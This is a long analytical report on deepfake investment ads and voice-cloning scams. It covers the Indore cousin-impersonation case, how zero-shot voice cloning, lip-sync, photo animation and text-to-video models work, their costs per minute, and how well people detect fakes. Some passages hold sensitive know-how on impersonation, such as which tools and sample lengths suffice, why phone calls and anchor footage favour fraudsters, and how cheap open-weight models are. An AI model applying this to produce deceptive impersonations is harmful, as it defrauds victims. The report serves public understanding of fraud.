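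The Washington Post's *AI hustlers stole women's faces to put in ads* (2024), one of the two reports in the record, provides good but narrower evidence, which covers only some of the videos of one woman. Loiek, a student at the University of Pennsylvania, found nearly 5,000 videos on Chinese social media that showed a Mandarin-speaking copy of her. She gave the newspaper a recording of direct messages, which indicated that scammers had made some of these videos with a HeyGen cloning tool.

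The Post mentions ElevenLabs only as an example of the companies whose tools can clone a voice and animate a speaker's lips, and doesn't tie it to a particular video. The reporters wrote only that scammers had "probably" used one of the new AI tools to alter Janse's image for an advertisement for erectile dysfunction supplements. The audio in the Williams advertisement came from an existing video of the adult film actress Lana Smalls, so that fake may not have needed a voice clone. Neither HeyGen nor ElevenLabs responded to the newspaper.

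Incident 683 also involves a different harm from most of the February cases. The scammers used the women's likenesses to sell products and spread messages, and the Post doesn't report that anyone lost their savings. The record shows that reporters can sometimes connect a commercial tool to deceptive advertising, but it isn't evidence that HeyGen or ElevenLabs tools were used in the investment frauds in the table.

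The ElevenLabs page lists six other incidents, and none of them is a deepfake investment scam:

- **485:** Joseph Cox, a journalist, used AI audio to get past Lloyds Bank's voice identification.
- **488:** Someone used AI voices to publish voice actors' personal details.
- **508:** Users of the forums 4chan and Reddit misused celebrities' voices in January 2023.
- **568:** Accounts on TikTok spread conspiracy theories with AI narration.
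- **690:** Supporters of ISIS produced propaganda broadcasts with AI news anchors.
- **833:** A Polish radio station replaced its hosts with AI presenters.

At least two of these, the bank test and the radio station, involved people with little reason to hide which tools they had used. Thieves do have reason to hide theirs, so a company's number of entries is a poor guide to its share of fraud. The count will be skewed towards tools whose users talk about them or whose names journalists already know. An obscure program could be used in many scams without ever getting its own page.

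### How investigators could identify a tool

A commercial voice-cloning service may be able to check its own logs to find out whether its tool made a fraudulent recording. To clone a voice online, a customer uploads a sample recording and types the words for the copy to speak. If the company keeps this material, it can search for the script of a fraudulent advertisement and find the account that ordered it. But someone first has to guess the right company and persuade it to look, and the company may tell the police but not a newspaper. If the fraudster ran an open-weight model on a private computer, no company has a log to search.

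Some makers mark what their tools produce, using a watermark hidden in the sound or picture or metadata attached to the file. Booth lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and ElevenLabs as backers of Content Credentials, a system that uses both, while the image generator Midjourney did not support it in January 2026. A mark that survives and records its origin can identify the tool directly. But metadata can disappear when someone screen-records a video, and a fraudster can choose software that adds no mark. Michailidis similarly expected people with malicious aims to ignore the mandatory labels planned by the EU.

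A maker can also offer a classifier trained to recognise its own output. ElevenLabs says its classifier can detect whether an audio sample came from its technology. This is one of the few methods a reporter could try without police help, if the advertisement is still available. A positive result would be informative, though the test can make mistakes. A negative result would suggest only that the audio didn't come from ElevenLabs, and background music or heavy compression could make it less reliable.

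Computers and phones that police seize may contain the software, subscription receipts, project files and the original clips. Private messages can also help identify the tool, as they did in Loiek's case. Researchers can also start with tools that sellers offer to scammers, such as the live face-swap program Haotian AI, but an advertisement doesn't connect a tool to a particular victim.

Most people who respond to a scam have more urgent things to find out than which tool made it. Western Australia's consumer watchdog heard about the Roger Cook advertisement on a Friday morning, identified the web domain's holder, and asked them to take the advertisement down. The domain holder could act straight away, while knowing the name of the editing software would have made no difference. In Greece, Greek City Times' *Greek Finance Minister Sues Facebook Page Over Deepfake Investment Scam* (2025) reported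 a lawsuit against the unidentified people who ran the page. The plaintiffs were pursuing whoever had published the video, regardless of the tools used to make it.

Victims can seldom help identify the tools either. The Ottawa couple dealt with a video, a website and someone who called them every day for weeks, and none of this would have shown them how the video was made. The original advertisement may also be gone by the time a victim talks to a reporter.

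An arrest makes it more likely, but not certain, that investigators will identify the tool used. Police in Malta arrested a 24-year-old woman over the video of Robert Abela, and Lovin Malta reported that one alleged victim had lost her life savings of more than €53,000. The AI Incident Database lists "money launderers" and "deepfake creators" among the parties in that case, so the woman arrested may not have made the video. Prosecutors can also prove fraud by showing that the defendant used a false video to obtain money, without establishing which program generated it.

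## How a voice is cloned and what it requires

Voice-cloning software can now imitate a person from a few seconds of speech, without having been trained on that person's voice. Researchers call this zero-shot cloning. It helps scammers because they can rarely get hours of clean recordings of a stranger's daughter but may well find a short video in which she speaks.

### From a short recording to new speech

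The user supplies a recording of the person and text for the clone to speak. Some systems first convert the recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026), in *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report*, describe an open-weight model whose embedding has 192 numbers. The model can also use an audio prompt, a compressed version of the recording that preserves details such as speech rhythm and recording conditions.

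The model then predicts how the new text should sound in that voice. Many recent systems predict speech tokens, much as a chatbot predicts the next piece of a word. Each token is a code that represents part of a brief slice of sound. Other systems predict a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency over time. Finally, a decoder turns the tokens or spectrogram into audio.

Microsoft's VALL-E, from January 2023, is the best-known early example of the token approach. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, gave it a three-second recording as the prompt. VALL-E's codec, the program that compresses the audio, produces 75 frames per second with eight codes in each, so three seconds of speech become 1,800 codes. During training, the team adjusted the model to maximise the probability

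*p*(C | x, P)

where x is the text, written as speech sounds, P is the set of codes from the prompt, and C is the set of codes for the speech that goes with the text. When someone uses the model, it draws new codes from the probabilities it has learned. The same sentence therefore comes out a little differently each time, and a user who dislikes one version can simply make another.

One of the team's experiments showed that the model takes the voice from the recording and the words from the text. When the researchers withheld the recording from the part of the model that produces the first code in each frame, the output's similarity to the real speaker fell from 0.585 to 0.236, but the share of wrong words stayed at 5.9%.

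Older systems typically learned from dozens of hours of one person's speech or a few hundred hours from many people, and they needed clean studio recordings. To add a new voice, developers often had to train the model further on that speaker. In 2018, a few systems could already clone a voice from three seconds of speech, but the results were much worse for speakers unlike those in the training data.

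VALL-E was trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 speakers, and ZONOS3-Mini on 6.1 million hours, about a hundred times as much. Developers collect this speech from other people once, to train the model, and a user then needs only a short sample of the voice to be cloned.

Voice conversion starts with speech instead of text. The software changes the speaker's voice while keeping the words. This suits a live call, because an impostor can answer questions and interrupt. With a text-based clone, a person or another program has to write every reply.

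*Closed-Loop Dual-Reference Guidance for Accent Control in Cross-Lingual Voice Cloning* (2026) compared a guided form of direct cloning with a two-step method that synthesised speech and then converted it to the target voice. The two-step method got 4.7% of words wrong, against 0.9% for guided cloning, and listeners usually judged the guided clone to sound more like the speaker. But the converted speech scored higher on an automatic measure of sound quality. The experiment focused on accents and converted synthetic speech, so it doesn't show how well conversion works for a person talking on the phone.

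### How researchers score a clone

Speaker similarity is the usual measure of likeness. Software built to verify speakers turns the clone and a real recording into two embeddings, a and b, and calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher score means the voices are more alike. Some researchers multiply it by 100. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) used three verification programs to calculate it. Each program measures similarity differently, so a 0.8 from one team isn't necessarily better than a 0.6 from another.

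Word error rate measures whether the clone spoke the right words. Speech-recognition software transcribes the audio, and the researchers compare the transcript with the original text:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the text

The VALL-E tests also had listeners rate how much each clip resembled the speaker on a scale from 1 to 5. On audiobook speech, the clones averaged 4.38 and real recordings averaged 4.5, though only six people gave ratings. The software's similarity scores showed a wider gap, with 0.580 for the clones and 0.754 for real speech. *VALL-E 2* (2024), which describes a successor, reported human parity on both collections of recordings that Wang and colleagues had used.

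Automatic scores have since become harder to interpret. In Clark and colleagues' tests on clean recordings in 35 languages, ZONOS3-Mini's clones scored 83.4 out of 100 for similarity, while other real recordings of the same speakers scored only 70.7. This is probably because people sound slightly different from one recording to the next, and the clone copies one particular clip. The team also used the same recognition and similarity software to improve the model and to grade it, which may have raised its scores. The scores are good evidence that a clone is intelligible and resembles its sample, but they can't show whether a mother would believe it was her daughter.

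### Open-weight systems in 2026

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-TTS in January 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it. According to *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the model can clone a voice from three seconds of speech in any of ten languages. One of its smaller versions starts producing sound after 97 milliseconds and needs about 17 seconds to generate a minute of speech. The team doesn't name the processor it used, so these figures don't show how fast the model would run on a cheap laptop.

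In an English test, the same version scored 0.829 for similarity, against 0.613 for an older model from ElevenLabs, a commercial service named in a few of the AI Incident Database's records.

Clark and colleagues tested ZONOS3-Mini, a free model that the American company Zyphra released in November, against the paid ElevenLabs v4 in German, English, Spanish and Chinese. On clean samples, the two were about equal in similarity, at 83.1 and 82.9, and ElevenLabs made slightly fewer word errors. On rougher, real-world samples, ZONOS3-Mini got 5% of words wrong and ElevenLabs 3%. The paid model's speech was therefore somewhat more reliable, but the difference was small.

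ZONOS3-Mini is also small. Its compressed versions take up roughly a gigabyte or less, and it generates speech in real time on a Pixel 9 phone or a MacBook Air. The comparison with ElevenLabs presumably used the full model. A slimmed-down decoder meant for phones and laptops lost about four points of similarity when reconstructing real recordings.

Three seconds of audio is closer to a minimum than an ideal length. With VALL-E, similarity rose from 0.382 with a three-second prompt to 0.484 with ten seconds. *Alania-2* (2026), a paper on a Turkish system, found that similarity rose from 0.56 at five seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 at 20 to 30 seconds. The model broke down with longer samples, and at two minutes 90% of the characters in the transcript were wrong. The cleanest 20 seconds of a recording also worked better than the first 20.

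| System | Sample of the voice | Equipment | Delay before first sound | Word error rate in its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E (2023) | 3 seconds | Not given | Not given | 5.9%, English audiobooks |
| Qwen3-TTS, smaller version (2026) | 3 seconds | One unnamed processor | 97 ms | 1.3%, English |
| ZONOS3-Mini (2026) | 1 to 60 seconds in training | MacBook Air; Pixel 9 | Under 450 ms; under 800 ms | 2.6%, clean samples in four languages |
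| Alania-2 (2026) | 3 to 30 seconds | Not given | 83 to 114 ms | Not given |

The teams used different texts and recognition software, so the error rates are not a ranking.

A more popular figure comes from the security company McAfee, which found that a three-second clip was enough for a clone with an "85% match" to the speaker. Arshad (2026) repeats the finding in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* but doesn't explain how McAfee calculated the match, so the number is hard to compare with any of the scores above.

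### What a minute of cloned speech costs

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, put the price of instant cloning from ElevenLabs at as little as $5 a month. At that price, a minute of speech costs $5 if it is the only one made that month, or 50 cents if the subscriber makes ten and the plan allows that many.

The paper also gives the price of hiring someone to clone a voice. In January 2024, calls using a copy of President Biden's voice told Democratic voters, estimated in the tens of thousands, not to vote in New Hampshire's primary. Paul Carpenter, a magician and hypnotist, made the 40-second recording with ElevenLabs and received $150, which is $225 a minute and 30 times the price of a month's subscription. The political consultant behind the calls could have bought the tool himself for much less, so he was presumably paying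 to have someone else do the work.

An open-weight model costs much less per minute. On an H100, a powerful data-centre processor, ZONOS3-Mini can generate 457 seconds of speech per second when it handles 64 requests at once. This comes to 27,420 minutes of speech per hour, so the cost is

cost per minute = hourly rent of the processor / 27,420

Even at an assumed rent of $10 an hour, a minute of speech would cost about 0.04 cents. A fraudster would seldom need the volume of audio that figure assumes, and the compressed versions generate only about 20 seconds of speech per second for a single user, which would raise the cost to a little under one cent a minute. Someone who owns a suitable laptop pays only for the electricity.

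These differences hardly matter for a scam that takes $1,000 from each victim. A beginner might prefer the $5 website because an open-weight model can take an evening to get working. However, the company behind the website can intervene.

### Whether listeners can tell

Barrington and colleagues ran one of the larger experiments on whether people notice a cloned voice. They used ElevenLabs to clone the voices of 220 American speakers from just two recordings each, and recruited 604 listeners online.

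In one test, 304 people heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers didn't tell them that some of the voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, the median listener answered "same person" 83.3% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11.1% for two different people with similar voices.

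The other 300 people heard one clip at a time and had to decide whether it was real or AI-generated. They recognised 60.8% of the clones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They did better with longer clips, though the average clip lasted only about five seconds. They also mistook about a third of the real recordings for fakes, so people who are told to be suspicious of voices will sometimes hang up on a relative who really does need help.

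People did somewhat better in earlier experiments. Barrington and colleagues cite three studies with accuracies between about 70% and 80%, none of which used the best commercial cloning tools. In one of them, by Mai and colleagues, fakes in English and Mandarin fooled fluent speakers about 27% of the time, according to Nautilus. Hearing examples of fake voices beforehand improved detection by less than four percentage points, and replaying the clips didn't help. The later drop in accuracy may reflect better clones, but the studies also differed in speakers and clip lengths.

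More recent results are mixed. Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* describes a 2025 study by Lavan and colleagues in which clones sounded just as realistic as recordings of people. But *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people classified real and artificial voices significantly better than chance. Both findings can be true, because listeners may find the two sets of voices equally lifelike on average and still detect a few of the fakes. Someone deciding whether to send money would also need to do much better than chance.

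The victim of a family-emergency call ought to have an advantage over these volunteers because she knows the voice, while Barrington's listeners were comparing strangers. But half the clips in the detection test were fake, and she has probably never had a fake call from a relative, so she may be less likely to suspect one. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati whom Arshad interviewed, finds that people are more inclined to believe a voice when its timbre resembles that of someone they know. Familiarity could therefore make a good clone more persuasive, even if it also makes a bad one easier to reject.

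### From clean recordings to a phone call

Background noise in the sample makes a voice harder to clone. In the *Alania-2* tests, noise 12 decibels below the speech, or about one-sixteenth of its power, made the model skip 29% to 49% of the words. A clip from a birthday party could easily be that noisy.

Other models work better with rough samples. With an embedding, ZONOS3-Mini's similarity fell only from 83.4 on clean samples to 77.3 on rough ones, though with an audio prompt it fell from 76.5 to 58.1. Extra training had already removed more than half of the word errors that the rough samples caused with audio prompts. Developers seem to be solving the problem of bad source audio, and it protects people less than it did a few years ago.

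Poor sound quality on a phone call probably helps the fraudster. A call usually removes some high-frequency detail and compresses the rest, which can hide a metallic tone or an odd breath. The fraudster can also blame a bad connection for anything that still sounds wrong. Barrington and colleagues didn't play their clips over a phone line, so their listeners may have had an easier task than someone who answers a call while distracted.

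How long the cloned voice has to speak also matters. In the California kidnapping scam of May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro heard her "daughter" say that she loved her and was scared. The caller then cut the voice off and gave all the instructions himself for the next five hours. A scam of this kind needs only a few seconds of artificial speech, which leaves the victim no time to ask the voice questions. The scammers can prepare the clip in advance, generating it as often as they like and keeping the best version.

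A long conversation is more demanding because the scammer has to answer whatever the victim asks, and any pause to type a reply may make her suspicious. The delays of around 100 milliseconds in the technical reports are measured from when the software already has some text, so they exclude the time it takes to compose an answer. Voice conversion avoids the typing, and a chatbot that writes the replies might too, but either one adds another piece of software that has to work during the call.

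### The call to Indore

On the night of 6 January 2026, a man called the play-school owner in Indore and said he was her cousin. The number closely resembled her cousin's, and she thought the caller sounded exactly like him. The New Indian Express' *Madhya Pradesh's first AI voice-cloning fraud reported in Indore* (2026) uses the pseudonym Smita Sinha for her.

He told her that a close friend needed urgent heart surgery at a private hospital in the city. He said he couldn't pay the hospital directly, so he would send her the money in parts to forward to a doctor. Messages arrived saying that the money was in her account, along with QR codes for the payments. One code was in the name "Hema", which is also the name of a doctor at the hospital. Sinha's daughter made four transfers totalling ₹97,500, about $1,080. The call lasted five minutes. When Sinha checked her account afterwards, no money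 had come in.

The money included teachers' salaries and loan instalments for the school. The next day her real cousin told her that he hadn't called.

If the voice was a clone, someone needed a recording of the cousin, who works for the police emergency service in the neighbouring state of Uttar Pradesh. None of the reports identifies such a recording. Free Press Journal's *Indore Cyber Crime* (2026) explains that fraudsters take short samples from social media, but this describes the method in general. It also calls the cousin her brother, perhaps because many Indians use that word for a male cousin.

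Besides the cousin's voice, the caller needed Sinha's number, the family connection, a similar phone number and the name of a doctor at a local hospital. The fake messages may have mattered most, because they made the request seem free of risk. Sinha believed that she was passing on her cousin's money and not spending her own. With those messages, a mediocre voice might have been enough, but a plain request for ₹97,500 might well have failed even if the voice had been perfect.

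Somebody may have spent months preparing the call. Her husband remembered that a stranger had phoned about three months earlier to ask about the play school, and that the conversation ended abruptly when he intervened. According to The420.in's *AI Voice-Cloning Fraud Strikes MP for First Time* (2026), investigators were looking into whether the earlier call was reconnaissance, though it could also have been from a parent looking for a school.

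### How anyone knows that it was a clone

NDTV's *Scamsters Use AI To Clone Cousin's Voice, Dupe Indore Teacher* quotes Rajesh Dandotiya, a senior police officer in Indore, as saying that the caller's voice was exactly like the cousin's, which "strongly indicates" AI. Neither he nor the newspapers mention a recording of the call. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1339* is more cautious than the police were. It has the database's usual "purportedly" in its title and lists the software as unknown.

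Sinha's testimony is weaker evidence of a clone than it seems, because she had last spoken to her cousin about two years earlier and had other reasons to think it was him, including the phone number and what the caller said. A man with a similar voice and accent might have convinced her without any software. In Barrington's experiment, the median listener mistook one real person for another in about one in nine pairs of clips, even when the clips played back to back. A fraudster who phones enough people will occasionally reach someone who mistakes the voice for a relative's.

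One can write the effect of such testimony as a change in the odds:

odds of a clone after the testimony = odds before × *p*(victim reports a perfect likeness | clone) / *p*(victim reports a perfect likeness | no clone)

The testimony is informative only if the two probabilities differ a lot. But the police mostly hear from people who paid, and people rarely pay a caller who sounds wrong. Those who paid can be expected to report a perfect likeness whether or not the fraudster used AI. The ratio is then not far above one, so most of the case for a clone has to come from what the police believed before Sinha came to them.

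It is still quite plausible that the Indore call used a cloned voice, because the tools were cheap and five minutes is a long time for an impostor to imitate a specific relative. But neither Qwen3-TTS nor ZONOS3-Mini can establish whether it did, since Hindi isn't among Qwen3-TTS's ten languages and Zyphra released ZONOS3-Mini ten months after the call.

This was probably not the first fraud of its kind in Madhya Pradesh, the state that includes Indore, although the police also thought it might be. In 2024 the Free Press Journal reported that a petrol station owner in Khargone, in the same state, had lost ₹50,000 to a caller who mimicked his daughter's voice and said she was under arrest. He had doubts at first, but then his daughter didn't answer her phone. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1566* is about an Indore man who lost ₹183,000 in November 2025 to a caller who sounded like his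 brother-in-law in Sydney. Editors added it only after the February roundup.

The hospital story appeared again later in 2026. Seth's *When your voice is no longer proof* (2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who sent ₹95,990 to someone who sounded like an acquaintance. In Bhopal, a security guard lost ₹35,000 to a caller who posed as a friend, and Free Press Journal's *Bhopal Cyber Fraud* (2026) describes the voice only as a "suspected" clone. Both men discovered the fraud by contacting the real person, which confirmed the impersonation but not how it was done. Seth notes that the Indian government has no separate national figure for voice-cloning fraud.

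A victim may also have heard a cloned voice but think she was fooled by a persuasive person, so her case will never be counted as AI fraud.

A voicemail or recorded call would give investigators something to analyse. Without one, they can still check whether the supposed speaker has ever spoken in public or posted a video. If the cousin in Uttar Pradesh has no recordings online, a clone is less likely, unless someone recorded a phone call with him first. The QR codes may be more useful than the voice, since each one leads to an account that investigators may be able to trace to a person.

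## How fake endorsement videos are made

In most of the scams Atherton cites in his February passage on fraud, the victim saw a recorded video, and any cloned voice supplied only the soundtrack. To match the picture to the soundtrack, a fraudster can redraw the mouth in real footage, animate a single photograph, or generate the whole scene. The incident records rarely show which method the fraudster used, but Thai PBS found the original broadcast behind one fake, which suggests that it was altered footage.

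### Redrawing the mouth in real footage

A lip-sync program needs a recording of the new words and a real clip of someone such as a finance minister. It keeps the background, the head movements and the upper half of the face, and generates only a mouth that matches the recording.

Early lip-sync systems needed separate training for each person. Those for Barack Obama typically needed a few hours of video of him. Later systems could handle people outside their training data, but they worked well only on still images. In moving footage, the mouth often fell out of sync with the sound. Prajwal, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2020), in *A Lip Sync Expert Is All You Need*, built Wav2Lip to keep the lips in sync in moving footage. For each frame, the program receives the face, a copy with the lower half blanked out, and a short stretch of the new audio. It predicts the missing half, and the finished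 face goes back into the original frame.

The hard part was making the program care about lips. During training, it tried to reproduce real faces, but the lips accounted for less than 4% of the error, so it could do well with the wrong mouth shapes. The team therefore added an "expert", a second network that had learned from about 29 hours of real video to judge whether five consecutive frames matched the sound. The expert turns the frames and the sound into two lists of numbers and compares them with the same cosine formula that researchers use to compare two voices. A low value added to the program's error. A third network penalised faces that looked artificial, which gave

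total error = 0.90 × picture error + 0.03 × sync error + 0.07 × realism error

Wav2Lip's lip-sync detector identified mismatched sound with 91% accuracy, compared with 56% for the one in an earlier system. Viewers preferred Wav2Lip's videos to videos from existing methods more than 90% of the time. The generated mouths were sometimes slightly blurry, but the team still released the program for anyone to download.

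More recent lip-sync programs use diffusion and produce cleaner pictures, but they are much slower. *Lip Forcing* (Cho, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared several programs on the same H100 processor. Wav2Lip produced 480 frames per second, while LatentSync, a diffusion model, produced 3.2. Wav2Lip scored 385 and LatentSync 118 on a measure of how far generated video departs from real video, where lower is better. The paper's own larger model scored 108 at 15 frames per second, and its smaller one scored 119 at nearly 32, which is faster than normal playback.

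Wav2Lip also scored higher for synchronisation than the real recordings, 8.56 against 7.95, which mostly shows a weakness of the score. A program can do well on such metrics by exaggerating the lip movements, as Kandinsky Lab points out in *Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (2026), a report on its own video model.

The method has trouble when the head turns quickly or the lighting changes, because the new mouth has to blend into a face whose appearance is shifting. Viewers can notice when the sound is out of sync with the lips by as little as a twentieth to a tenth of a second. The rest of the face and body still moves as it did in the original speech, so a minister may raise his eyebrows at a moment that doesn't fit the new script.

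A small experiment in *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026) suggests that redrawing the mouth makes fake speech much more convincing. Ten people in their twenties judged videos with replaced speech. They were right 87% to 88% of the time when the picture was unchanged, but only 35% to 37% of the time after Wav2Lip, a six-year-old program, had adjusted the lips. Ten people is a very small sample, but the gap is large.

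### Animating a photograph

Someone who has no suitable footage can start from a single picture. Kandinsky Lab's model, released in October 2026, takes a photograph, a speech recording and a written description of how the person should speak. Unlike a lip-sync program, it must generate head movements, blinks and gestures as well as mouth movements.

It does this by diffusion. During training, the developers mixed real video *x* with random noise *ε* in varying proportions:

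*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x* + *tε*

Here *t* runs from 0 (clean video) to 1 (pure noise). The model learns to predict *v*, the direction from the video to the noise, so subtracting *tv* from the mixture gives an estimate of the clean video. To generate a new video, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, using the photograph to set the person's appearance and the speech to guide the lips. The basic version takes 50 steps and a faster one takes 16.

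The result is five seconds long, or 125 frames. For a longer video, the model generates another five seconds from the same photograph and a compressed version of the frames it has just produced. Small errors can then build up. If the lips come out a little too red in one segment, that colour is fed into the next, and they may get steadily redder.

Meituan's LongCat team trained its model to continue from its own imperfect output to address this problem. According to *LongCat-Video-Avatar 1.6 Technical Report* (2026), the open-weight model can now make videos more than ten minutes long, which is long enough for an investment advertisement. Expert reviewers found changes of colour or resolution in 3.1% of the previous version's videos and in none of the new version's.

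The team also compared LongCat 1.6 with commercial services, using 508 pairs of images and speech recordings and 33,051 votes on which of two videos was better. With ties counted as half a win, it beat HeyGen 72% of the time and Kling Avatar 2.0 77% of the time, but lost to OmniHuman-2.0 75% of the time. Kandinsky Lab ran a smaller test against an earlier LongCat model, HeyGen and Kling, using 80 Russian-language examples. Reviewers preferred the lip synchronisation of Kandinsky Lab's larger model in 54% to 62% of judgements, and the other system's in 4% to 15%.

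Developers ran both tests on their own models, but in each one a free model matched or beat some paid services. Someone without a powerful processor may still find HeyGen worth paying for.

Viewers can prefer one of two videos even if neither would pass for real. LongCat 1.6's realistic videos averaged 3.44 on a five-point scale when 270 people rated them for human likeness. Experts watching at half speed found lips that didn't match the audio in 82.5% of all its videos, barely fewer than with the previous version. Viewers would presumably miss many of those mismatches at normal speed.

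The remaining faults are often in the mouth and hands. In selected examples, the LongCat team found lopsided lips and unnatural hand poses in HeyGen's output and exaggerated mouth shapes in OmniHuman's. One setting of the team's own model had given people greenish teeth. Profile views are probably difficult too. Kandinsky Lab trained its model on clips in which software could follow one speaking face without interruption. Fast head turns often break that tracking, so the training clips included fewer of them. A frontal photograph also shows little of the side of a face.

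### Generating the whole scene

A text-to-video model doesn't need a picture. It starts from noise too, but a written description guides the entire scene, including the room, the clothes and the camera. Some models can also use a reference image as the first frame of the clip.

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, generated 2,420 clips of people speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. They took 271 real clips and had a language model describe four frames from each one. One description specified a woman with wavy blonde hair and a cream sweater, in a dark red chair in front of a purple backdrop. Seven video models generated clips from the descriptions, and the three open-weight models also generated versions that began with the real first frame.

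Given only a text description, a model generates an invented person who fits it. To imitate Greece's finance minister, a fraudster would normally also need a picture of him, unless the model had already learned his face. But text alone is enough for the medical scams in which a "doctor" recommends a cream, because the doctor doesn't have to be a real person.

All the clips in the DF26 collection last five seconds. Errors tend to grow over time, so the paper's figures show the last frame of each clip, where the picture has drifted furthest from the starting image. To make a two-minute interview from clips this short, a fraudster has to keep the face, room and clothes consistent across many of them. This matters less for ordinary advertisements, which cut between shots every few seconds.

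Sound makes a convincing video harder to produce because the mouth movements have to match the words. Some models now generate speech and video together. Google's Veo 3, for example, produces dialogue with matching lip movements. But someone who wants a specific cloned voice may still have to add it afterwards and adjust the mouth with a lip-sync program.

### What a minute of video costs

The cost of running a model on a rented processor is

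cost per minute = hourly rent × seconds of processing per minute of video / 3,600

The table uses the same assumed rent as for cloned speech, $10 an hour. Where a speed is given in frames, the table uses a video rate of 25 frames per second. The times in the first five rows are for an H100 processor, and those in the last two are for an H200, a version with more memory.

| Model | Method | Processing time per minute of video | Cost at $10 an hour |
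|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Lip | Lip-sync | 3 seconds | 1 cent |
| Lip Forcing, smaller model | Lip-sync | 48 seconds | 13 cents |
| LatentSync | Lip-sync | 7.7 minutes | $1.29 |
| Kandinsky S2V Lite, faster version | Photo animation | 8.6 minutes | $1.43 |
| Kandinsky S2V Pro, faster version, high definition | Photo animation | 2.25 hours | $22.50 |
| LTX 2.3, faster version | Whole scene | 36 minutes | $6.00 |
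| Wan 2.2 | Whole scene | 6.6 hours | $66.00 |

These are computing costs, not the retail prices of services such as HeyGen or Kling. They assume the first attempt succeeds, so someone who keeps one take in five pays five times as much. The script, the voice and the editing also take time.

Video is far more expensive than speech, which costs less than a cent a minute to generate at the same rental rate. But even the $66 minute of video costs much less than the first $250 lost by one Canadian victim in Atherton's list, whose losses reached $1.7 million. A fraudster can also show the same video to any number of people. The price therefore doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle, at least for someone with the technical skill to run these models.

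Kandinsky's larger model takes about four times as long to generate video in high definition as in standard definition, and its slow version would need nearly 13 hours to make a minute of high-definition video. A fraudster whose victims watch on phones has little reason to spend the extra time.

### Why anchors and politicians are easy to imitate

Animating a photograph takes only one good picture, so most people with a social media account have already published enough material. With politicians and news anchors, a fraudster can also search hours of well-lit, mostly frontal footage for a clip with the right length, posture and setting, and change only the mouth. Of the 71 official statements in the DF26 collection, 62 came from a set of videos of politicians and other public figures, and the same people appear repeatedly.

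The format of a news bulletin also makes it easier to fake. The newsreader sits in a familiar studio, faces the camera, rarely turns to the side and moves very little, and a desk may hide the hands. Kandinsky Lab's 1.17 million training clips also show single speakers whose faces stay in view, so a bulletin closely resembles the model's training data. A video of the same anchor cooking dinner with her family would be harder to make and less useful, since viewers don't expect investment advice in that setting.

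A person scrolling on a phone may watch an advertisement for only a few seconds, and the small screen and compressed picture hide some of the blur around a mouth. Atherton argued that the fake has to convince viewers only until they act. In an investment scam, they may only have to click a link or enter a phone number in a form, after which a person or a website takes over the persuasion. By then, most of the faults that the LongCat reviewers caught at half speed would make no difference.

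Impersonating a famous person has some disadvantages for the fraudster. Many viewers know how the prime minister normally talks, and he can publicly deny the endorsement. The old footage that makes a lip-sync video easy to produce also lets fact-checkers find the original, as they did in Thailand. But fact-checks and denials usually come after the advertisement has run, and a denial may never reach the people who saw it.

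### Whether viewers can tell

In the DF26 experiment, people recognised 52.6% of the fake clips and 76.0% of the real ones. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, took part in 232 sessions. In each session, they judged 30 silent five-second clips, half of them fake, from DF26 and two other collections of deepfakes. They could replay each clip up to ten times. They recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes from the other two collections, which contain more face swaps, lip-sync videos and animated photographs.

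The results for individual tools varied widely:

| Tool | Method | Share of fakes recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LTX 2.3, faster version | Whole scene from a first frame | 25.2% |
| Wan 2.2 | Whole scene from a first frame | 33.6% |
| LatentSync | Lip-sync | 45.3% |
| Veo 3.1 | Whole scene from text | 47.5% |
| Kling 3.0 | Whole scene from text | 58.5% |
| MEMO | Photo animation | 70.5% |
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | Whole scene from text | 76.5% |
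| SadTalker | Photo animation | 80.3% |
| Diff2Lip | Lip-sync | 82.6% |

Participants called 24.0% of the real DF26 clips fake, so they should call about the same share of generated clips fake if those clips have no visible flaws. By that standard, they couldn't tell clips made by LTX 2.3, an open-weight model, from real footage, although this result rests on only 107 answers.

The choice of tool seems to matter at least as much as the method. LatentSync and Diff2Lip both redraw mouths, but people caught Diff2Lip's fakes nearly twice as often. Newer models aren't always more convincing. People recognised 75.2% of clips from Wan 2.6 as fake, but only 52.1% of clips the older Wan 2.2 made from text. The photo-animation programs in the test were older than the current Kandinsky and LongCat models, so their results are a poor guide to what a fraudster could do with the newer ones.

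One experiment seems to contradict DF26 on clips made from images. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips of film scenes, historical footage and nature. Participants recognised 79% of the clips made from a still image, mostly with an earlier LTX model, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had made from text. Progress between the two LTX models probably explains much of the difference from DF26, but the subjects also differed, and the experiment used only six clips for each method.

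The paper's figures don't really support the general tendency to suspect AI that it describes. Participants mistook 36% of the real clips for fakes and about 43% of the fakes for real clips. They were unusually suspicious only of nature scenes, where they judged about half of the real footage to be fake.

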